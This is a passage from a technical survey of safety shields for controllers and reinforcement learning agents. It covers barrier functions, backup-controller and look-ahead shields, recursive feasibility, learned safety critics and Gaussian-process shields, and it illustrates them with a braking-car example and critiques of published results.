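which are always 10 m/s² apart. At 6 metres and 4 m/s, they allow any acceleration from −14 to −4 m/s², and the brakes cannot deliver any of these. Cohen and colleagues state that their results do not account for input bounds. Their result also would not cover the aircraft above, which has three limited outputs but only two inputs.

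Another approach merges all the barriers into one. Their minimum is nonnegative exactly when every barrier is, but it has a kink wherever a different barrier becomes the smallest, and the shield's action can jump there. A smooth substitute for two barriers is

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂)).

The smooth minimum always lies below the true minimum, so the shield excludes part of the safe set. When the two margins are equal, the gap is (ln 2)/κ. A larger κ reduces this gap but makes the action change more sharply.

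Merging leaves the shield with a single inequality but does not resolve a conflict. The merged function works as a barrier only if an action that meets its condition is always available, and Cohen and colleagues point out that early work on merging did not address this requirement.

### Barriers from a backup controller

Most systems have no simple formula for the braking distance, so a backup barrier function computes its equivalent by simulation. The designer supplies a backup controller and a small backup set in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. At each step, the shield simulates the backup controller taking over for the next T seconds. The barrier's value is the smallest margin to any limit along this path, or the margin to the backup set at the end of the path if that is smaller. With full braking as the car's backup, the smallest distance to the wall along the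 path is 10 − p − v²/4, as before.

A shield could switch to the backup when this value reaches zero. The barrier version instead corrects the proposed action gradually, which requires calculating how the current action affects each later point on the path. It therefore simulates a sensitivity matrix θ alongside the path, using θ̇ = Jθ, where θ(0) is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of the dynamics under the backup controller. The shield then imposes a barrier condition at each of many sampled points on the path.

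Breeden and Panagou prove that if a barrier is the worst margin along the path the backup controller would follow, and that margin varies smoothly with the state, the backup action always meets the barrier condition. A poor backup controller may shrink the set of states the barrier allows, but the rule can still be followed.

Imposing a separate condition at each sampled point, as is common, can undo this advantage. For example, suppose the car is at 4 metres and moving at 4 m/s, with a gain of 0.5. The first point on the path is the car's present position, 6 metres from the wall, so the condition there limits the speed to 3 m/s. No acceleration can change the speed instantly, so the program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the car at 8 metres.

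Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, found such failures in a similar system, whose position had to stay between −1 and 1 and whose acceleration was limited to the same range. With a 2-second backup path and 42 conditions, the usual filter had no solution in part of its own safe set. They then added a variable ω ≥ 0 to the quadratic program to multiply the gain in all the conditions, and the filter had a solution throughout the set. In the car example, ω = 1.5 is enough for full braking to meet the conditions at every point on the path. The multiplier does not weaken the protection at the edge, because a margin of zero stays zero when multiplied.

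Finding a suitable backup set and controller is usually the harder task, as *Braking within Barriers* (2025) notes. Weak actuators often allow only small sets around a few safe operating points. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, combine several such sets. A system that can stay in one of two sets can also stay in their union, but an ordinary filter confines it to the set in which it started. Their filter instead uses the conditions

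ḣⱼ ≥ −α(hⱼ) − ωρ(hⱼ − h),

where hⱼ is the barrier of set j, h is the largest of these barriers and ω ≥ 0 is again up to the program. The function ρ is zero only when its argument is zero and positive otherwise. The condition therefore applies in full to the set with the largest margin and can relax for the others, which lets the system move from one set to the next. The method still requires compatibility, and a sufficient condition is that one action can satisfy the conditions of all the sets that contain the current state.

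Ong and colleagues tested the method on two simulated spacecraft. The first was a satellite that had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a safe direction. With five backup sets, it could follow a path around the border of the permitted region. With only one, it could not reach the border. The second spacecraft orbited an asteroid, and its thrusters could accelerate it by at most 0.00025 m/s² along each axis. It had to stay outside a debris field and within 1,225 metres of the asteroid. All four filters tested kept it within these limits, but the one that combined four backup sets followed the desired orbit most closely. Ong and colleagues assume that checking the path at sampled times is enough.

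### Budgets as barriers

The same method works for a cumulative budget. Let R be the remaining budget and c the amount the next step uses. R must stay nonnegative and the step reduces it by c, so R can serve as a barrier function, and the barrier condition becomes c ≤ αR.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, which amounts to this rule with a gain equal to one divided by the number of steps left. The shield divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps to get an allowance for the next step, and a second factor lowers this allowance in dense or changing traffic. If the proposed action would exceed the allowance, the shield instead executes the action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle.

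A budget of 10 for 100 steps gives an initial allowance of 0.1 per step. If the first 50 steps use none of the budget, the allowance rises to 0.2. If the first step uses 5, the allowance falls to about 0.05. As long as every step stays within its allowance, the average budget left for each remaining step cannot fall. Apart from the traffic factor, the limit therefore tightens only after an overrun, which occurs only if a step uses more than predicted or the shield finds no action within the allowance. This differs from Tomashevskiy's description of the shield as tightening as the budget runs down.

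The proof assumes that an action within the allowance always exists. This assumption fails in a dead end. Like a one-step check, a limit on the cost of the next step does not keep the system from entering a dead end.

In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, the shield reduced a learned controller's average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 percent. Reductions for individual tasks ranged from 84 to 96 percent, but when traffic in the merging task was most variable, the rate fell only from 2.5 to 2.0 percent. Tomashevskiy compared the shield only with an unshielded controller, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from tracking the budget, and a fixed limit on each step might have done as well.

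*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the state with a budget x, the expected cost that the agent may still incur. A neural network, the critic, estimates the lowest future cost that can follow each action. The agent chooses its actions at random from a distribution. If the average cost of that distribution, according to these estimates, would exceed x, the shield mixes in the safest action, the one with the lowest estimate. Suppose x is 0.5, the agent's distribution has an average cost of 0.8 and the safest action has a cost of 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the shield has to choose the safest action half the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Each action also comes with its own share of the budget, which determines the expected cost allowed from the next state on.

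The guarantee covers only the expected cost, which is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the initial budget, Δ the critic's largest error and γ < 1 the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later costs. The bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.1 adds 20 to it, which is twice the budget in four of the paper's six test tasks.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other learning methods, using three random starts for each. In two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the budget throughout training. In two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it did so after a short initial period. In two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it, and ProSh earned less reward than two of the less safe methods. PPO-Saute, which like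 ProSh adds the remaining budget to the state, stayed within the limit in both goal tasks but earned almost no reward. In one of the speed-limit tasks, however, PPO-Saute was safe and earned the highest reward.

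## Look-ahead shields that keep a way back available

A backup barrier function simulates the backup controller and turns the result into an inequality. A look-ahead shield uses the same simulation more directly, accepting an action only if it has a complete plan for what to do afterwards. It stores that plan in case it rejects the next proposed action.

The shield has to start with one valid plan. At each step it then does the following:

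1. Predict the state to which the proposed action leads.
2. Simulate a backup plan from that state for a fixed number of further steps.
3. If the whole trajectory keeps every limit and ends in the terminal set, execute the proposed action and store the backup plan.
4. Otherwise, execute the next action of the plan already in store. If that plan has run out, use the terminal controller, which is the rule that keeps the system in the terminal set.

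For the car, the simplest terminal set is the set of states where it is stopped at or before the wall, and the terminal controller keeps it stopped.

Suppose the car is at 4 metres, moving at 4 m/s, and the controller proposes +2. That action takes the car to 6.25 metres, and full braking then takes it to 8.5 and then 10.25 metres. The trajectory breaks the limit at the third step, so the shield rejects the action. It instead executes the braking plan it stored one step earlier, which stops the car at 8 metres.

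### Why a plan always remains

Suppose the shield has a valid plan of n actions, u₀ to uₙ₋₁, and is about to execute u₀. The plan takes the system from its present state x₀ through x₁, x₂ and so on to xₙ, which lies in the terminal set. If the model is correct, u₀ brings the system to x₁. The shield can then drop u₀ from the plan and add the terminal controller's action, κ(xₙ), at the end:

u₁, u₂, …, uₙ₋₁, κ(xₙ).

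This plan is also valid, because the shield has already checked every state up to xₙ and the added action keeps the system in the terminal set. If the system starts with a valid plan, the same argument applies at every later step, so the shield's problem always has a solution and the system never enters a dead end. This property is called recursive feasibility.

The proof makes no assumptions about the nominal controller. The shield also doesn't need to find a new plan after the first, because the old plan, shifted by one step, can always be used instead. But the proof does require that the model is correct, the check covers every limit, and the terminal controller works.

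### How far to look ahead

The table gives the largest acceleration, in m/s², that each look-ahead shield accepts at 4 metres and 4 m/s. The number of steps includes the proposed action.

| Steps | No terminal set | Plan must end at a standstill | Plan must end in the viable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No valid plan | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | No valid plan | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | No valid plan | 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | −2 | 0 |
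| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a terminal set, a short look-ahead allows unsafe accelerations. Any acceleration above 0 makes a crash unavoidable, but a two-step look-ahead allows +2 and a four-step look-ahead still allows 0.29.

If the plan must end at a standstill, a short look-ahead makes the shield too restrictive. The car cannot stop within three steps, so the shield has no valid plan, and with four steps the car can only brake fully. With five steps, just enough to coast once and then brake to a stop, both versions give the correct answer, 0, but a faster car would need more steps.

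If the terminal set is the whole viable set, the shield only needs to look one step ahead, because the set already accounts for braking. A larger terminal set therefore allows a shorter horizon. The designer can either compute a large set beforehand or use a smaller one and have the shield simulate further ahead at every step.

A shield that looks too few seconds ahead can miss the last chance to recover. The gliding aircraft's energy lasts about 26 seconds and its engine needs 8 seconds to respond, so the throttle must open by about the 18-second mark. A 5-second look-ahead without a terminal set detects no problem until about the 21-second mark, 3 seconds too late. A shield would open the throttle in time if its plans had to cover at least 8 seconds and end in powered flight within both limits.

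Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, measured this trade-off on a simulated seven-joint robot arm with a heavy load and weakened motors. The arm had to reach a target without hitting a cylinder. Their controller uses model predictive control, which means it plans ahead, executes the first action and plans again. It optimises the task directly instead of correcting another controller, but its safety constraints are those of a look-ahead shield.

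Wang and colleagues used a terminal constraint that required the last predicted state to have a nonnegative Hamilton-Jacobi value. A grid over 14 variables would be too large to compute, so they estimated the value with a neural network. They compared this controller with one that had no terminal constraint, and with a third setup in which a filter used the same network to correct the second controller's actions. They ran each of the three from 100 random starting states, with time steps of 0.04 seconds.

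| Steps ahead | Collision-free, no terminal constraint | Collision-free, with terminal constraint | Collision-free, filter | Mean planning time without and with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% | 10 and 34 ms |
| 8 | 70% | 81% | 83% | 13 and 29 ms |
| 10 | 81% | 84% | 88% | 16 and 30 ms |
| 12 | 83% | 84% | 90% | 19 and 31 ms |
| 15 | 84% | 88% | 82% | 23 and 35 ms |

The terminal constraint helped most with the shortest horizon, where it raised the collision-free share by 27 percentage points. With a horizon of 15 steps, it added only 4. The filter did slightly better overall in simulation. On a real arm, the controller with the constraint avoided a virtual obstacle in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for the controller without the constraint. This result is encouraging, but ten trials is a small sample.

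### Switching, correcting or replanning

Look-ahead shields differ mainly in what they do when a proposed action fails the check.

Model predictive shielding hands control to a fixed backup controller for that step. If the car starts at 4 metres and 4 m/s and its controller keeps proposing +2, the shield brakes for three steps, until the car is at 7.75 metres and moving at 1 m/s. The car can then accelerate for one step before the shield has to brake again. It keeps switching between braking and accelerating, and reaches the wall after eight steps, or 4 seconds.

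This design needs only one simulated run of the backup per decision, which for the car at this speed takes about five evaluations of a two-line model. The backup controller doesn't have to succeed from every state, because the shield checks each time whether it will succeed from the current one. The model can be a simulator with no usable derivatives. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) caution in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that a backup that takes long to reach its terminal set can still make the simulation too slow for real-time use.

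A predictive safety filter searches for the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one. In the notation of Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, simplified here, it solves

minimise ‖a − u₀‖² over u₀, …, uₙ₋₁, with every predicted state and action within its limits and xₙ in the terminal set,

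where a is the proposed action. The later actions don't affect the objective and serve only to show that a way out exists. With five steps and a standstill at the end, the filter changes +2 to 0 at 4 metres and brakes fully from then on. The car arrives at the wall after five steps, or 2.5 seconds.

This gentler correction requires an optimisation at every step. How long that takes depends heavily on the model and the solver, and Frauenknecht and colleagues name slow convergence as a main limitation of their filter. Planning problems with similar constraints give an idea of the range. For a robot arm with four moving joints, Lunardi and colleagues' solver finished 99 percent of its runs within 4.2 milliseconds, with one iteration per run. Wang and colleagues' solver, which could take up to 15 iterations and evaluated a neural network in each, averaged about 30 milliseconds.

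Neither design considers whether the recovery helps with the task. A robot whose backup is to stop will halt in front of an obstacle even if it could drive around it. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plan the recovery itself. When a proposal fails, their shield searches for the n-step plan that maximises

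Σ γⁱR(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where the sum covers the n planned steps, R is the reward for a step, γ discounts later rewards, and Q is the learning controller's own estimate of the reward to come after the plan ends. The fixed backup must be able to recover the robot from every state along the plan. If the search finds no plan, the shield uses the fixed backup, so a failed search costs performance and not safety.

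They tested both versions on eight tasks in which a simulated robot had to pass moving obstacles or rotating walls with a gap. In the paper's results table, the version with a fixed backup intervened about 90 times per episode on average, and the planning version about 21 times. These averages match the 76 percent reduction they report, but their text gives higher averages of 124.1 and 24.7.

The benefit varied greatly by task. In the hardest task, with two thick rotating walls and a robot that could accelerate in any direction, the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The fixed backup had kept pushing the robot back out of the first gap. With a single wall, both versions earned 11.6. Part of the improvement comes from training, since each learning controller trained with its own shield.

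Planning took 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened. The search covered 1,000 states over five steps and ran as unoptimised Python on a single thread. This planning time would just fit into the car's half-second step, but it is 80 times too long for a robot arm that needs a new action every 5 milliseconds.

### Terminal sets that are only approximately right

The proof of recursive feasibility adds one action at the end of the old plan. If the terminal set is not exactly control-invariant, that action may not exist. Terminal sets for complex robots are usually not exactly control-invariant, because designers have to approximate them numerically.

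Lunardi and colleagues avoid this problem by constraining states before the end of the plan. Suppose the plan has three steps and its last state lies in the approximate set S. One step later, the same state is only two steps away, so a plan that enters S after two steps must exist. Their receding-constraint controller makes this a hard requirement and moves it one step closer each time. It also uses a soft constraint to steer the last state of each new plan into S. When that state reaches S, the hard requirement moves to it. The controller therefore has several steps to find a new entry into S, whereas a controller with an ordinary terminal constraint must find one immediately.

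Recursive feasibility then needs a weaker property than control invariance. The system must be able to return to S from every state in S in exactly K steps, where K is the same for all states and no greater than the horizon. It may leave S in between as long as it keeps the limits. An earlier proof from 2024 allowed a different K for each state. Lunardi and colleagues correct this, because each new plan may enter S at a different state, and the next return could then stay out of reach indefinitely.

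A parallel version solves one problem for each step of the horizon, each requiring the plan to enter S at that step, and uses the plan that enters S latest. This version places an even weaker condition on S.

Both versions also have an emergency procedure for when the computer doesn't find a new plan in time. The robot follows the old plan into S while the computer works out how to stop from there. This is safe if the robot can stop from every state in S and the computation finishes before the robot arrives.

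The main test had 400 simulated runs, in which four joints of a robot arm moved its tip close to a ball and the ground. With a horizon of 15 steps, the controller without a terminal constraint failed in almost 70 percent of runs. Requiring the arm to be at rest at the end of every plan prevented all failures, but it raised the tracking cost to more than 30 percent above the optimum. With a horizon of 45 steps and a large safety margin around S, the receding-constraint controller failed in under 2 percent of runs, and its tracking cost was around 15 to 18 percent above the optimum.

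These results support the method more than they support the assumptions in its proof. Lunardi and colleagues checked 100,000 states near the edge of S. Control invariance failed at 0.91 percent of them, and the condition for the receding constraint failed at 0.69 percent. Only the weakest conditions failed much less often, at 0.02 percent of states for the parallel version. The emergency procedure probably accounts for part of the method's low failure rate, because the simpler controllers in the comparison didn't have one.

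### Planning with an uncertain model

A predictive filter searches for any plan that satisfies the model, so it can choose a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues address this for models made of several neural networks trained on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. Where their predictions differ, there was probably too little training data.

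For each state and action, the filter divides the noise variance by the sum of the noise variance and the variance between the networks' predictions. If the noise variance is 1, this ratio is 0.8 when the variance between predictions is 0.25, and 0.2 when it is 4. Every step of a plan has to keep the ratio above a threshold.

The filter also predicts a region of possible states at each step instead of a single state. It starts from the measured state and enlarges the region with each step to cover noise and the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics with a linear model. Each region must lie entirely within the limits, and the last must also lie entirely in the terminal set.

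On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the predicted regions contained all 100,000 trajectories. Frauenknecht and colleagues then tested a simpler version on a pendulum, the cart and a drone with 12 state variables. During training, it led to fewer violations than an earlier filter that used neural networks without the uncertainty constraint, and the difference was larger for the cart and the drone. The controllers earned similar rewards. The simpler version leaves out the error terms that the proof needs, so these results show that the constraint is useful in practice but do not demonstrate guaranteed safety.

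### Switching at the limits of performance

A filter that corrects actions near the edge of the safe set slows a system that has to operate there, such as a racing car. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, leave the fast controller's actions unchanged and focus the proof on the recovery controller. They compute a tube around a recovery path. Inside the tube, the recovery controller keeps the system within every limit, and the distance to the path shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). If the tube has radius r and disturbances push the system away from the path at a rate of at most γr, the system stays in the tube.

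During operation, a monitor predicts where the fast controller will take the system and when it will first leave the tube. Switching at any moment before then is safe. The monitor chooses when to switch by weighing how much recovery would help against how abruptly the controls would change. A poor choice makes the handover rougher but does not affect the guarantee.

In simulation, the method flew a four-rotor drone around an obstacle of uncertain size. The drone reached the goal safely in all 20 trials, in an average of 5.2 seconds. A backup barrier filter was also safe in all 20 but took 6.7 seconds. The tube let the drone stray at most 8 centimetres from the recovery path before the switch, so the time saved probably came more from following one path at a time than from the fast controller's speed. An ordinary barrier filter collided in every trial, but this is weak evidence against barrier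 functions because the filter was enforcing distance from a ball of radius 0.30 metres, while the obstacle's half-widths were between 0.66 and 0.80 metres.

Berrueta and colleagues also ran a simplified version on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, at up to 20 m/s. In 30 minutes, the system switched to a more cautious line eight times, and each switch reduced the car's sideways error. In the switch they describe in detail, the monitor predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds ahead. They did no comparison run without the monitor, so it is unclear whether the car would otherwise have left the track. The proof covers a single switch, and returning to the fast controller requires a further condition that they leave to future work.

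### Testing for a way back without knowing the limits

All of these shields need a list of limits to check. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) avoid the need for a list by testing whether an action can be undone. They assume that a system can never leave an unsafe state, such as when a robot is broken. So if the system can return from the next state to its current, safe state, the next state must also be safe.

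The shield simulates the proposed action, then tries many random action sequences in the simulator to find one that brings the system back to within a distance δ of where it was. If it finds one, it accepts the action. Otherwise the controller proposes another action, and after a set number of failures the shield ends the run.

Pflueger and Everett simulated 300,000 short runs of a robot moving at random among 15 obstacles to see how well this test identifies safe actions. The test never accepted an unsafe action. It wrongly rejected safe actions 264,064 times with δ = 0.075 and 27,974 times with δ = 0.15, mostly close to obstacles. A larger δ, however, makes the test more likely to accept an unsafe action. In reinforcement-learning experiments, their method did better than two earlier methods based on reversibility and came close to a shield that knew the true limits.

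Getting back to an earlier state can be much harder than staying safe. Suppose the car coasts from 4 to 6 metres at 4 m/s. Full braking makes it safe in four steps. To return to 4 metres at 4 m/s, it must stop at the wall, reverse to its starting point and accelerate again, which takes 17 steps. A shield that looks only ten steps ahead for a way back would reject coasting, and a car without a reverse gear could never pass the test.

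The assumption that unsafe states are permanent matters even more. An overflowing water tank can drain back to its earlier level, so an action that makes the tank overflow would pass the test. The method suits limits whose violation ends the run, as a collision does, but not limits on temperature, pressure or level.

### What breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the system arrives exactly where the model predicts. If the shield lets the car coast from 4 metres and the brakes then deliver only 1.8 m/s² instead of 2, the car hits the wall. A shield that simulates the backup plan with the guaranteed 1.8 m/s² would instead require braking of at least 0.37 m/s² at 4 metres. When errors are harder to bound, the shield must account for regions of possible states or add a margin. When Lunardi and colleagues changed the masses and inertias of the simulated arm's links by up to 10 percent,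 every controller except the one that planned to stop had failures, and larger margins reduced those failures.

Solvers can also fail to find a valid plan when one exists. Of the 500 simulated runs with Wang and colleagues' terminal constraint, 83 failed. In 72 of these, the solver stopped satisfying the terminal constraint before the arm hit the obstacle, although the arm's state was still safe according to the learned value. A stored plan is meant for this situation, but the shield executes it without new measurements, so small model errors accumulate until the solver succeeds again.

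A late answer from the planner has the same effect as no answer. On a real arm with a 10-millisecond step, Lunardi and colleagues' solver finished in time in at least 99 percent of cycles, but the complete program finished in time in only 92 percent. The part of the system that sends commands to the actuators therefore needs its own copy of the stored plan so it can continue when the planner is late.

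Softening the terminal constraint keeps the solver from reporting failure, but the plan may then end outside the terminal set, and the next step may have no valid plan. Suppose a one-step filter for the car penalises the squared overshoot beyond the wall ten times as heavily as the squared correction. At 4 metres it chooses an acceleration of 0.14 m/s² instead of 0, and the car can no longer stop before 10.16 metres. Every predicted state up to that point is within the limit, so the shield would log no violation. In Lunardi and colleagues' tests with horizons of up to 30 steps, a softened terminal constraint led to more failures than any of their three methods.

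With several limits, the shield has to check each step of the one backup plan it would execute against every limit, including the actuator range and any limit on a stored resource. The easiest mistake is to check only some of them. If the car must also keep moving at 1 m/s or more, full braking avoids the wall but breaks the minimum speed limit. Checking each limit against a separate backup plan doesn't help, because the plans may be incompatible, like the gliding aircraft's two escape routes.

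## Recovery policies and risk estimates learned from data

A look-ahead shield needs a model that reliably predicts several steps ahead. Engineers often have no such model for a robot that handles loose objects, walks on rough ground or relies only on a camera. They may still have records of what the system did and when it broke a limit. They can use these records to train a shield to estimate how risky an action is and how to recover from it.

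### The safety critic

A safety critic is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates the chance of breaking a limit later if the system takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π. Let c(s) be 1 if state s breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. The estimate should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ the action that π chooses there, and γ a discount factor of at most 1. If the system has already broken a limit, the score is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the average score one step later. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side for each recorded step, so information about a violation spreads backwards from the step just before it to earlier ones.

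With γ = 1, Q is the probability of ever breaking a limit. With a smaller γ, a violation that is certain to happen k steps ahead scores only γᵏ, so a shield that rejects actions scoring above a threshold ε reacts to that violation only if γᵏ > ε.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses different values of γ and ε for different tasks. The table applies four of these pairs to the car at 4 metres and 4 m/s. If the car accelerates at +2 m/s² from there, it will go past the wall three steps later, whatever it does next.

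| γ | ε | Steps ahead at which a certain violation triggers the shield | Score of +2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.125 | Accept |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.275 | Reject |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.512 | Reject |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.614 | Reject |

With the first pair, the shield allows the acceleration that makes the crash unavoidable. One step later, every action scores 0.25, and the shield intervenes too late.

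Discounting also means that ε can't be read as the highest acceptable probability of failure. With γ = 0.8, a 40 percent chance of a violation at the next step scores 0.32, while a certain violation six steps away scores 0.26. A threshold of 0.3 therefore blocks the first and allows the second. Setting γ close to 1 would reduce this distortion, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a very high γ spreads the estimated risk so widely that the critic's estimates barely differ between safe and unsafe states.

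### Recovery RL

Recovery RL was an influential early use of such a critic as a shield. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to minimise Q. At each step, the shield executes the task policy's action if its score is at most ε and the recovery policy's action otherwise.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded data that include violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. They tried two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network that outputs an action directly, and the other uses a learned model of the dynamics to search for low-risk actions.

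Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks, including mazes and pulling a block out of a group without toppling any, and on a surgical robot arm guided by camera images. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot, where each method had three runs. Learning from recorded data was essential, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results in the block task.

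A designer can use the ratio to compare methods, but not to judge whether any of them is safe enough. A method with 1,000 successes and 50 violations scores about the same as one with 19 successes and no violations.

The recovery policy was already in control in 83 to 86 percent of violations in the maze where the agent knew its position, and in 95 to 98 percent in the basic block task. In these cases the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak to avoid the violation. Late detection is plausible in the maze, which used the settings in the first row of the table. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger.

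### Why the estimate depends on the controller

The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the combined policy, which includes the task policy and the shield's interventions. Its scores therefore depend on the task policy it filters.

Suppose the car coasts from 4 metres at 4 m/s. It reaches 6 metres and can still stop at the wall if it brakes fully. But if the combined policy has so far accelerated from there, the recorded runs end in a crash two steps later. Coasting then scores γ³, the same as accelerating, so the critic's scores do not distinguish the safe action from the fatal one.

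The opposite error can occur when a cautious controller produced the data. An action may have a low risk score because that controller always braked afterwards. If engineers install a more aggressive controller, the old scores can underestimate the risk until the critic has learned from new data. A shield based on a fixed backup controller does not have this problem.

### A shield with Gaussian-process predictions

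Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, keep the backup controller fixed and learn the dynamics. A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. The variance is small near recorded data and grows with distance from it. The shield uses one Gaussian process for each state variable to predict how much that variable will change in the next step.

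The shield applies the test from model predictive shielding. A state is recoverable if, after the proposed action, the backup controller can safely return the system to its terminal set within N steps. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the shield requires the return to succeed with probability at least 1 − εₜ, where εₜ is the risk allowed at step t.

The check works as follows:

1. Start from the measured state, with the sensor noise as the initial uncertainty.
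2. Predict the mean μ and covariance Σ of the state after the proposed action, and then after each backup action.
3. Around each mean, construct the ellipsoid (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ z², where a standard normal variable stays below z with probability 1 − εₜ.
4. Accept the action only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one also lies in the backup controller's set.

The input to every prediction is uncertain, so the exact distribution of the predicted state is generally not normal. The shield approximates it with a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

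For εₜ = 10⁻⁴, z is 3.72. Suppose the proposed acceleration for the car at 4 metres and 4 m/s is −1 m/s², after which full braking should stop it at 8.94 metres. If the standard deviation of the stopping point is 0.2 metres, the uncertainty set extends to 9.68 metres and the action passes. If it is 0.3 metres, the set extends to 10.05 metres, and the shield brakes instead. More data near this state could reduce the uncertainty enough for the same action to pass.

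The calculation needs no random simulations. With simulation, each check would take about 46,000 runs without a failure to confirm, with 99 percent confidence, that the risk is at most 10⁻⁴. The calculation's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon N.

### From risk per step to risk per run

The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the risks at the individual steps. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98 percent, and a run of 1,000 steps with probability at least 90 percent. For an unlimited run, the allowed risks must shrink so that their sum stays finite, for example

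εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to ε. If ε is 5 percent, the first step may carry a risk of 3 percent, the tenth 0.03 percent and the hundredth 0.0003 percent. The shield therefore becomes much stricter as the run goes on.

The proof assumes that the system starts in the backup controller's set, that the dynamics are smooth, that the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates are correct and that the normal approximation is good enough. Also, z comes from a one-dimensional distribution, so it only keeps the risk of breaking one linear limit at one moment to at most εₜ. With four limits and ten predicted steps, the total risk could be up to 40 times as high. With four state variables, an ellipsoid with z = 3.72 contains only about 99.2 percent of a normal distribution, and containing 99.99 percent takes a z of about 4.85. A designer can easily correct this with a larger z, but the shield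 then accepts fewer actions.

The method also needs more prior knowledge than the term "unknown dynamics" suggests. Engineers must supply the backup controller and the set in which it works, and computing that set normally requires a model. The shield learns how far beyond that set the system can safely go.

The table compares the shield with the planning version of model predictive shielding by Banerjee and colleagues, which uses the exact dynamics, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which has no shield and limits the expected number of violations. Both shields were safe in 100 percent of the runs measured at the end of training.

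| Task | Stated lower bound on safety | Reward, Gaussian-process shield | Reward, known dynamics | Reward, CPO (safe runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 98% | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (100%) |
| Balance it while moving at a set speed | 98% | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 90% | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Avoid an obstacle, easy position | 98% | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100%) |
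| Avoid an obstacle, harder position | 98% | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Combined constraints, first layout | 98% | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90.0%) |
| Combined constraints, second layout | 98% | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4%) |
| Road with a speed limit, one dimension | 99% | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97.4%) |
| Road with a speed limit, two dimensions | 99% | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 (96.9%) |
| Hopping robot | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) |

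These results for small systems are encouraging. The safety figures leave out early training, when the Gaussian processes were still inaccurate and violations occurred. Some differences in reward mean little, because results varied widely among the five training runs. In the first layout with combined constraints, for example, the standard error was 6.4 for an average reward of 4.7. Goodall and Belardinelli also removed the noise and disturbances for the shield with known dynamics, which made its task easier.

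The method's main practical weakness appeared with the hopping robot, where the shield intervened at every step. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright but never used its learned policy. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small set of states in which it works.

### Learning the backup policy as well

A later paper by Goodall and Belardinelli, *RECREG* (2026), removes the need for a ready-made backup controller. They train a backup policy whose only objective is to minimise the chance of a violation, and the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following that policy. Once the backup policy has learned to brake, the shield can allow the car to coast at 4 metres, even if the task policy would accelerate next.

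RECREG has three modes. The first knows the transition probabilities and computes the risk directly. The second estimates those probabilities by counting what followed each action. The third learns the risk over a fixed horizon of H steps without a model, using

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[max{c(s′), Qᵢ₊₁(s′, b(s′))}],

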